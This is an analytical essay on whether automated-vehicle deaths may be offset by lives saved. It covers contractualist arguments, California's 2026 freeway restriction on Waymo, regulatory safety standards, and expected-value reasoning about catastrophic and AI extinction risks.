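Frick's principle also gives priority to people whose danger is already certain. In one of Frick's cases, Jones is this time a miner trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Under this principle, the mine should rescue Jones because no other miner has as strong a complaint. If the same money reduced the risk for 1,000 other miners, it would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that when the number is large enough, other moral principles must override Jones's complaint.

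Rüger points out that the safety work saves two people only on average. The chance that it saves at least two is about 60%, whereas Jones is certain to die without rescue, so an ex post contractualist could still rescue him rather than let him die for the sake of the others.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) offers a new defence of favouring identified people. In its example, someone must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The chance of killing someone is the same either way. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may be empty, in which case there is nobody to owe one to. On this view, being identified matters only as a sign that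 a real person is at risk.

That defence gives little support to the usual preference for identified victims of automation. After a release, newspapers can name the people the cars have killed, but nobody can name the 500 who would otherwise have died. Those 500 are still real people, and their existence is about as certain as a forecast can make it, because a fall of 500 in a yearly toll of 1,000 is far too large to be chance. By Zameska's test, they have as good a claim to consideration as the people the cars killed.

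### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

So far, a death the system causes has counted the same as one it prevents. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and would not let a surgeon kill one patient to provide organs for five. The comparison with a release is imperfect, because the surgeon needs the patient's death to save the others. A pedestrian's death saves nobody, and the company would want the fault gone.

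Patrick Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, imagines automated cars halving the 32,000 yearly road deaths in the US by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith described a similar trade to audiences, who were mostly untroubled. But Lin suspects that people would balk at saving all 32,000 and killing 31,000 new victims, although that is also a net gain. One could require the cars to save two or three times as many people as they kill, but Lin sees no principle behind any particular ratio.

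Using a ratio also requires deciding which deaths the system causes, and that decision can change the result, just as deciding which deaths are new can. If caused deaths count twice, the invented system passes easily when only the 50 new deaths count as caused, but fails when all 550 do. There is a case for the wider count, because many people killed in familiar kinds of crash would have survived under human drivers.

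Lin doubts that the new victims' rights are violated, because people have a right not to be killed by others but no right never to be in an accident. On this view, different people have had the bad luck. The argument is persuasive for a random sensor error but less so for a fault that the company knows about and could repair, because the next death would then result more from the company's decision than from luck.

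Other philosophers look for a level of risk below which endangering people is permissible. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, quotes James Lenman's comparison between a permissible drive in the country, which exposes the locals to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and an impermissible hobby of setting off explosions in a kitchen, which exposes the neighbours to a one-in-ten risk. If the risk of the 50 new deaths is spread across everyone, the fault adds one in a million to each citizen's yearly risk of death. If only pedestrians bear it, the fault adds one in 20,000 to each pedestrian's risk. A limit between these two figures would allow the release in the first case and forbid it in the second.

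Burri objects that people seldom know the size of the risk they impose. A dog owner may know how often dogs in general injure people, but not how dangerous their own dog is on a given walk. A fleet operator has much better statistics, but still can't determine from them the risk to a particular pedestrian on a particular street.

Limiting the risk that each agent may impose raises a further difficulty when one company replaces millions of drivers. Suppose 25 million people in the invented country drive. Together they kill 1,000 people a year, but on average each driver exposes any given citizen to a yearly risk of less than one in a trillion, which no plausible limit would forbid. A company that ran every car would kill 550 people a year and expose each citizen to a risk of 11 in a million. The limit could prohibit the company while permitting the drivers, only because the drivers' total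 risk is divided among 25 million people.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is even weaker for a regulator, which licenses human drivers as well as automated ones. If it refuses the new system, it continues to license the people who cause 1,000 deaths, so it can't claim that it merely allows those deaths to happen. A company is in a different position because it is responsible for putting only its own cars on the road. That is a good reason to make it pay for the harm they do and fix their faults. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers what compensation can add to the justification for useful but dangerous routine activities. A company can't give money to the dead, but it could support their families and spend money in advance on safer crossings.

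In 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot, and she said she thought it would. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues that her answer treats road safety as a choice between two death tolls, as in the puzzle where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A city can also build protected cycle lanes or require automatic braking. These options affect what pedestrians can reasonably reject, though they are no argument for keeping human drivers while the lanes are being built.

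Suppose the automated cars could drive more slowly near pedestrians, which would cut the new pedestrian deaths from 50 to 5 and the number of car users saved from 500 to 400. Each pedestrian's extra risk would fall from 50 in a million to 5 in a million, now less than the 8.2 in a million reduction in each car user's risk. Under Frick's principle, this restricted release would be better than both an unrestricted one and none at all. The country would have 605 road deaths a year, 395 fewer than with human drivers and 55 more than if the cars drove at full speed.

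## Limits on netting in automated-vehicle regulation

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because of incidents in construction zones. Waymo was reporting no injuries in those incidents, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The state's published explanation addressed only the danger in construction zones, not crashes prevented elsewhere.

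### California's freeway order

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into construction zones, and the company stopped all freeway rides that month. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a federal recall report in June listed more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

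The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its restriction on 11 November, and the order became public six days later.

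California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets one test for approving a deployment and another for restricting it immediately, and neither calls for a comparison with human drivers. The department approves a deployment if the company's evidence satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Restricting a permit normally takes 30 days' notice, but the department can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". It can limit the fleet size, hours, area or type of road. The company may demand a hearing, which the department must provide within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

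*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes largely isolated, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's taxis continued to run on ordinary streets in California.

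On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. At the end of the month it still had no repair for the freeway fault and was keeping the cars off freeways. The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo provides evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

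Someone who decides by net benefit could still support the order. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its 95% figure is weak evidence about the driving that California stopped. In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive.

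The pause probably causes few deaths. If each of the 4,488 cars would have driven 50,000 freeway miles a year, which is a generous assumption, human drivers covering the fleet's yearly total would cause about three deaths at the average American rate for all roads, and freeways are safer than average. A two-month pause would therefore cause about half a death, even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone and people drove all those miles instead. Some passengers will instead take slower routes on ordinary streets, where crashes are more common, and a full calculation would include those trips too.

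### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle must reduce net harm to be acceptable, but that this is not enough. Their first criterion is a positive risk balance under comparable conditions, which rules out comparing new cars on quiet streets with old cars in snow. A vehicle must also meet their five other criteria.

One limit Koopman and Widen place on netting is that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. The groups they name include road workers, children, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. In one of their hypothetical cases, a computer driver causes a series of crashes at emergency scenes. Public pressure forces the manufacturer to update the software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse at such scenes. A strict comparison would require waiting for that data, but Koopman and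 Widen expect that the public would not wait.

A car must also not drive negligently. Drivers are legally negligent if they take less care than a person of ordinary prudence would in the same circumstances, and Koopman and Widen would apply this "reasonable driver" test to computer drivers. If a reasonable person would have stopped at a red light, the computer should have stopped too, however many other crashes it has prevented. A person who commits a homicide isn't excused for having saved a thousand lives, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer driver differently.

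The comparison is convincing about responsibility, since a surgeon with an excellent record still has to answer for a patient who dies through carelessness. But the hospital doesn't usually close the operating theatre, and a court can make a manufacturer pay for a negligent death while its cars stay on the road. The homicide argument therefore shows that a company cannot use its net benefit as a defence, but not that releasing the car was wrong.

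It can also be hard to say what a reasonable driver would have done. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating. Waymo has a model of an attentive human driver for judging such cases, but it covers only how the driver responds once a conflict is visible. Koopman objects in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that good drivers also slow down beforehand where trouble is likely, such as on a street full of pedestrians.

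Koopman would go further than liability and prohibit any behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. But it is unclear how to count violations when thousands of cars have in effect the same driver. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars broke a serious traffic rule once in ten years, each would have a better record than many people, but the software, counted as one driver, would commit about 449 violations a year. A fair rule would have to account for how far the fleet drives without excusing a fault that the company could correct in every car at once.

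The next of the six criteria is conformity with the industry's safety standards. Before release, there is too little driving to measure deaths, so a forecast of net benefit depends on how well the system is engineered. Following recognised standards gives outsiders some reason to believe the forecast. Koopman says the car industry is unusual in having no practical expectation that companies will follow them.

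Regulators also assess the risk of each feature separately. They can recall a car for a particular fault, such as rolling through stop signs or entering flood water, even if its overall crash rate is good. The last criterion covers broader questions of ethics and fairness, including who bears the danger while companies test on public roads.

Much of the case for these criteria is a prediction about public acceptance. In Koopman's variant of the school-bus case, automated cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings. He expects their deaths to dominate the news. He is surely right, but that doesn't establish that the country should go back to 40,000 deaths a year.

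### Existing rules compared

Safety rules differ in how far they allow a gain in one place to offset a harm in another. The last column of this table applies each rule to the invented country, where automated cars prevent 500 deaths of a familiar kind each year and cause 50 of a new kind.

| Rule | Requirement | Can the 500 excuse the 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Globally at least equivalent | Total risk is no higher than with the existing system | Yes |
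| Careful and competent driver | The cars are at least as safe as such drivers | Partly, but against a stricter baseline |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Risk is reduced until further measures cost grossly too much | Not if a reasonable repair exists |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk is socially unacceptable | Not automatically |
| European expert recommendation | No category of road user is worse off | Only within each category |
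| UN lane-keeping regulation | The system causes no foreseeable and preventable collision | Not if the collisions were preventable |

The "globally at least equivalent" principle comes from French railways and permits the most netting. The hypothetical cars would pass with 550 deaths compared with 1,000, and would still pass with 999.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also concerns overall safety, but it sets a stricter baseline, that of a careful and competent driver. The invented cars in the earlier example failed to meet it. Separately, the Act aims to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. It also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so a car that often ran red lights without hitting anyone could fail despite a good crash record. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission, whose 2022 report preceded the Act, also recommended against transferring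 risk to vulnerable groups.

"As low as reasonably practicable" is a general principle of British safety law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a repair that prevents the 50 deaths costs £300 million a year, and the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects the repair, because its benefit is only 50 × £2 million, or £100 million. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company must pay up to £1 billion, so it has to make the repair. The 500 lives saved elsewhere do not affect this calculation. If the only precaution is to delay the release, however, the deaths that the delay fails to prevent count against it, and the principle may favour going ahead.

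Absence of unreasonable risk is the usual standard in car engineering and the basis of California's approval test. The international standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. Waymo's twelve release criteria are one attempt to define the standard more specifically. Under them, a low predicted collision rate alone is not enough for approval. But no formula combines the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far a strong result on one criterion makes up for a weak result on another.

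A car can also show no unreasonable risk and still make the roads more dangerous. Koopman imagines a city where every automated car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars may have no particular defect for a regulator to recall, only somewhat poor judgement overall, but deaths would rise once they replaced older and better drivers. It makes sense to use both the unreasonable-risk standard and a net figure, because a search for specific faults would miss this general mediocrity, and a net figure can hide specific faults.

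The European Commission's expert report of 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. This permits netting among pedestrians, for instance, but not between pedestrians and car occupants. The report also suggested that automated cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The recommendation is not law, and its effect depends on how finely a regulator divides road users into categories.

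The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, is the strictest about collisions that the system itself causes. While active, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. If such a driver would have avoided the crashes that caused the 50 new deaths, the system is in breach even if it prevents 500 other deaths. Crashes that no driver could have avoided do not count as a breach. The regulation covers only one kind of motorway driving, where foreseeable situations are easier to list than on a city street.

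### A category limit as a constraint

A category limit is a cap on one kind of harm that applies however large the net benefit is. In the notation used earlier, the authorities choose the option with the largest net benefit N, but only among the options that satisfy

Sⱼ ≤ Lⱼ

for every limited category j. Sⱼ is the expected harm in that category with the system in use, and Lⱼ is the most that the authorities will allow. With a limit of five deaths a year from the new fault, the invented system is not permitted, even though N is 450. The European recommendation is the special case in which the categories are groups of road users and each limit is the baseline, so that Sⱼ ≤ Bⱼ.

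A limit on new deaths works differently from giving them extra weight. If each new death counts three times, preventing enough deaths elsewhere can still offset it. Above a limit, no number of deaths prevented elsewhere can offset a new death, while below it a new death counts no more than any other. Koopman prefers limits because a single weighted score allows safety gains for one group to offset harm to another. He gives the analogy of someone shut in a room for several days, who needs enough air and enough water and cannot make up for having no water with extra air.

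Koopman adopts Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting an option once it is good enough in every required respect, instead of seeking the largest possible N. On this approach, a car that meets every limit should go on the road without waiting for further improvement. Koopman accepts that this may at first save "not-quite-as-many lives" as seeking the best total would.

The number of lives lost because of a limit shows how heavily it weighs one kind of death. In the earlier example, automated cars that slowed down near pedestrians caused 5 new deaths a year instead of 50, but prevented 100 fewer familiar ones. A limit of five new deaths a year would force the authorities to choose the slower cars, and on balance 55 more people would die each year. The limit would prevent 45 new deaths but allow 100 more familiar ones, so it is worth having only if a new death is at least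 2.2 times as bad as a familiar one, or if the limit has some other benefit. Regulators who set a limit should publish this ratio, because otherwise a much higher one, such as 20, could go unnoticed.

A limit that applies only to the new system is also unfair. Human drivers would fail many plausible limits, such as a cap on deaths from drunk driving, yet nobody proposes banning human driving.

Compliance is also hard to demonstrate before release. Five deaths a year in the invented country is one per 14.8 billion miles. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 44 billion miles without such a death, more than 160 times what Waymo had driven by mid-2026. A practical limit therefore has to apply to something more frequent than deaths. California acted on cars entering closed lanes, which it could count long before anyone died. But nobody knows how many incursions correspond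 to one death, which weakens such a measure.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the invented system is ready today and its engineers need a year to remove the new fault. A regulator with a limit of zero holds the system back until they finish. For simplicity, the cars take over all driving as soon as they are released.

| Decision | Deaths in year 1 | Deaths in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
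| Release now, repair after a year | 550 | 500 | 1,050 |
| Wait a year for the repair | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Release now, never repair | 550 | 550 | 1,100 |

Waiting prevents the 50 deaths from the new fault but allows 500 ordinary road deaths that the system would have prevented, so 450 more people die. The regulator can say that nobody died of the new fault. But the badness of deaths from that fault could justify the delay on its own only if each were at least ten times as bad as an ordinary road death.

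In practice, waiting through the first year would cause far fewer deaths, because new fleets start small. If the cars did only 1% of the driving in year 1, waiting would lead to 4.5 additional deaths instead of 450. The strict limit does the least harm at the start, when the fault is also least understood, and steadily more as the fleet grows. Delay could still cause more deaths indirectly if it also postponed the later expansion.

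### When a limit is still defensible

If a fault is cheap to repair, that is usually a reason to order the company to fix it rather than delay the release. Delay may still be better if the company can't be relied on to keep its promise to repair cars already in use.

Waymo's record gives regulators some reason to doubt such promises. The freeway incursions resumed after the summer's update. Federal investigators are also looking at nearly 3,000 Waymo cars because the taxis kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of those violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix. When a previous repair has failed, regulators can reasonably require evidence that the next one works before the cars return to the same conditions.

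Limits also give companies a reason to make repairs. Under pure netting, the hypothetical company could let the new fault grow from 50 deaths a year to 499 and still have a positive balance. The more deaths of familiar kinds a system prevents, the more deaths of new kinds netting allows. Koopman asks whether a company that has prevented one passenger's death may use the "recovered risk budget" to run red lights. A regulator who checked only for a positive balance would not object to a neglected repair, but one who chose the best available option would also object to it.

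Under strong assumptions, the incentive can even justify the year's delay. If the company would never repair the fault after release, waiting causes 450 more deaths in the first year and then prevents 50 a year, so it takes another nine years to offset the first. If there is a 50% chance that the company would make the repair anyway after a year, it takes eighteen years. A fine, or a deadline after which the permit lapses, could secure the same repair without the 450 deaths, so delay is a last resort for regulators who lack those powers.

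Strict consequences can also discourage companies from being honest about safety problems. California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's freeway recall covers its whole fleet, so a company in its position might hesitate to file one. The rules reduce the temptation to delay or avoid filing by also permitting immediate suspension if a company misrepresents safety information.

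Poor data is a weaker reason for a limit than it seems. Suppose the system will cause either 50 new deaths a year or 1,000, and nobody knows which. Releasing it still saves lives on average unless the chance of 1,000 is above about 47%, the point at which expected new deaths exceed the 500 it prevents. Doubt justifies more caution when the forecast comes from a company with an interest in a low figure, or when the cars would be hard to recall. It is also a reason to release a few cars first, set a limit on warning signs such as near misses, and relax that limit as more data comes in.

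A restriction often sacrifices far fewer lives than a ban. Suppose all 50 new deaths in the invented country happen on freeways, where the cars also prevent 60 of the 500 familiar deaths they prevent overall. Keeping the cars off freeways would avoid 50 deaths but allow 60, a net loss of 10 lives a year, compared with 450 under a ban. If the cars prevented only 40 deaths on freeways, the restriction would save a net 10 lives a year, and someone who cared only about the total would impose it too. Which case California's order resembles depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, which Waymo's published crash comparison does not cover.

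## Catastrophic outcomes and the limits of expected value

A disaster that can happen only once may give no warning signs to count, unlike Waymo's trips into closed lanes. Expected value can also fail as a guide to such a disaster in three ways. The expected loss may be infinite, so no benefit could offset it. The expected loss may be finite but depend almost entirely on a guess about a tiny probability. Or each release may look worthwhile by itself, even though a long series of them makes ruin nearly certain.

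A guess can decide the result. Suppose the authorities in the invented country are considering an AI system that would save 450 lives a year but might, in any given year, kill all 50 million inhabitants. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 50 deaths a year and the system passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 500 and it fails. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 years without the disaster to show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000. The authorities therefore have to rely on judgement, and estimates of the chance of something nobody has ever seen can easily differ by a factor of ten.

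### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An expected loss becomes infinite if outcomes get worse faster than they get rarer. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that global warming may be such a case. His "dismal theorem" depends on both uncertainty about how widely outcomes could vary and a utility function that falls without limit.

The uncertainty is about how much people will consume about two centuries from now. Economists often assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme outcomes become rare very quickly. This requires knowing the distribution's scale, which determines how widely outcomes spread around the average. Here the scale depends on how strongly the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases, which researchers have to infer from a limited number of studies.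 A forecaster must therefore average over every scale consistent with the evidence, including a few very large ones that would make disasters common. The resulting distribution has fat tails, so the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a bell curve's.

The utility function is one that economists use routinely:

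u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a common choice, then u(c) = −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

This invented example combines η = 2 with a fat-tailed risk. Let one unit be the utility people lose when consumption halves once. After n halvings, they have lost 2ⁿ − 1 units. Suppose the chance of exactly n halvings is 1% divided by n⁴.

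| Worst case included | Chance of that case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 halvings (a thousandth of today's consumption) | 1 in a million | 0.017 units |
| 20 halvings (a millionth) | 1 in 16 million | 0.19 units |
| 30 halvings (a billionth) | 1 in 81 million | 31 units |

Thirty halvings are about a fifth as likely as twenty but roughly a thousand times as bad, so the expected loss keeps growing as the analyst includes worse cases. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the expected loss would level off at about 0.014 units.

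Strictly, Weitzman's theorem is about how much present consumption people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That amount becomes infinite because the value of an extra unit grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman didn't think anyone should take the infinity literally. People die well before their consumption falls to a billionth of today's, so he set a floor on consumption, based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If they value a life at 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. But he thought a whole civilisation would presumably be valued much more highly, and nobody knows how much more. The floor makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends on where the analyst sets it. In the invented example, the expected loss is about 0.016 units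 if losses are capped at 100 units, and 0.57 if the cap is a million.

His probabilities were also rough. He used 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, with an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He argued that this uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution more important, because it is part of what makes the tail fat.

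### What the critics reject

*Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) argues that an infinite price does not justify unlimited spending. Suppose people could put a tenth of today's consumption into a store that survives any disaster. Their descendants would always have at least that tenth, so another unit of consumption would no longer be infinitely valuable to them. The best amount for society to save is therefore finite, though certainly more than zero.

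This works only if the store is safe. Millner's objection in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) is that cutting emissions makes a climate disaster less likely but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption. If the policy leaves the tail fat enough, expected welfare can still be minus infinity however much society spends. Using a common estimate of climate damage and one standard distribution for warming, Millner finds that expected welfare stays finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, η would have to be below 1.15.

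Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, disputes both the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the assumption that the tails are fat. Under the first assumption, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also thinks the tails are probably too thin. Evidence from ancient climates puts an upper limit on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and the falls in consumption that economic historians have recorded do not seem to have a fat enough tail. The historical evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes only disasters that somebody survived.

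Nordhaus adds that if no policy can stop the largest asteroids, they make no difference to what anyone should do, however large the expected loss. Similarly, a catastrophic risk counts for or against releasing a system only to the extent that the release would change that risk.

Millner finds the arguments for thin tails less convincing. Physics may well limit how far temperatures can rise by a given date, but consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature, and certainly would before the air reached the boiling point of blood. He rejects the utility function instead. Related functions that stay finite at zero consumption give finite answers even with fat tails, and the tail then has little influence for plausible parameter values. Choosing among these functions means deciding how bad the end of a society would be, which is an ethical question. Asking the public may not settle it. Millner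 shows that when a planner combines many people's utilities, the social loss can be infinite even if each person's loss is finite, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the result.

If a release decision counts only deaths among people now alive, the loss can't be infinite, because the population is finite, but the result is still sensitive to guesses. If the authorities in the invented country also counted future generations, and expected future people to outnumber those now alive by a hundred to one, the highest acceptable yearly chance of disaster would fall from about 1 in 111,000 to about 1 in 11 million.

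### Ruin over many releases

Suppose each release of a new AI system carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody recovers, and that these chances are independent. The chance of surviving 1,000 releases is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

so ruin is more likely than survival, although each release was 99.9% safe.

Maximizing expected value can mean going ahead with every release, even if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If each release also makes the survivors 1% better off, it multiplies expected welfare by 0.999 × 1.01, or about 1.009. After 1,000 releases, expected welfare is about 7,700 times its starting level, but there is a 63% chance that everyone is dead. After 10,000 releases, expected welfare is far higher, but the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. The average stays high because the accumulated gains are so large in the few cases where people survive.

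In Thoma's rescue case, averaging over 100 choices protected the planner because the other rescues could still go ahead after one failed, and their successes made up for it. Ruin ends the series, preventing later gains and wiping out earlier ones. Independence made the rescues safe in total, but here it makes ruin almost certain. If the 0.1% instead reflected doubt about one shared fact, such as whether systems of this type can cause ruin at all, 1,000 releases would be hardly more dangerous than one. The danger would also stay small if the risk per release fell quickly. If it halved each time, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2%.

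For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 independent releases, the risk of catastrophe from each would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and nobody could demonstrate a risk that low from experience.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would forbid any action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. Those who propose the action would have to supply the evidence. The rule covers only risks of ruin, so that it does not paralyse ordinary decisions. The faulty update that kills 10,000 people in one night would be a disaster, but the country could withdraw the cars and carry on, so the usual weighing of costs and benefits would still apply.

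The restriction makes the principle much more reasonable than a general demand for proof of safety, but it doesn't settle how much evidence makes a suspicion worth acting on. Refusing to release a system can also be dangerous. If an AI system might help stop a pandemic that would otherwise cause ruin, its opponents can't show with near-certainty that withholding it is safe.

### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

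Catastrophe can also go inside the calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American today it is about 6. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at some point further growth no longer justifies the danger.

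With δ at 1%, the planner stops when v(c) reaches 10. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), v(c) rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If η is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With δ at 2%, the planner never starts, because v(c) starts at 6 and 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

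Poorer people have more to gain. If η is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. For them, the same 2% risk is equivalent to losing 5% of that consumption, against a gain of 10%, so they would want to go ahead, unlike the average American.

Jones's other model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept in return for different benefits.

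| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds so little because utility has an upper limit when η is above 1. On Jones's figures, with η at 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and the maximum is 7, so unlimited consumption would raise utility by only a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

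This limit does not apply to longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the added years are as good as the earlier ones. Because extinction takes away years of life, the gain and the loss are also in the same units. In a simple model with no discounting and the same number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

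Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at η = 2, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more future years of life depend on AI.

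Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are made up, and the models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a limit. The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, whether because they are averse to catastrophe or because it prevents all later generations, would accept less risk. The figures in the table are for one gamble on the whole technology. A developer who took a 4.9% risk with each of 14 releases would have about an even chance of causing extinction.

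### Several catastrophes at once

A planner who considers catastrophes one at a time can make the wrong choice even if every estimate is correct. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

Suppose a country faces ten threats, and averting each one would cost 10% of its income but bring a benefit worth 12%. Averting all ten would leave it with 35% of its income. Long before then, giving up another tenth would hurt far more than it did at the start. The benefit of averting one threat also depends on which others remain. If the only danger is a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the country can expect to last about 100 years, and removing that danger lets it last indefinitely. If there is also a 10% yearly chance of extinction from another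 cause, removing the 1% danger only extends the expected time from about nine years to ten.

Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* describes how Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven threats, including viruses, nuclear terrorism, floods and earthquakes. Which of them society should avert depended in a complex way on how risk-averse and patient it was, so the best choice can be hard to guess. A regulator who assesses an AI system's catastrophic risks should also ask what other catastrophes the country faces, and whether the system makes any of them less likely.

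### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

A story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) also illustrates the trouble with ruin over many releases. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by just 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

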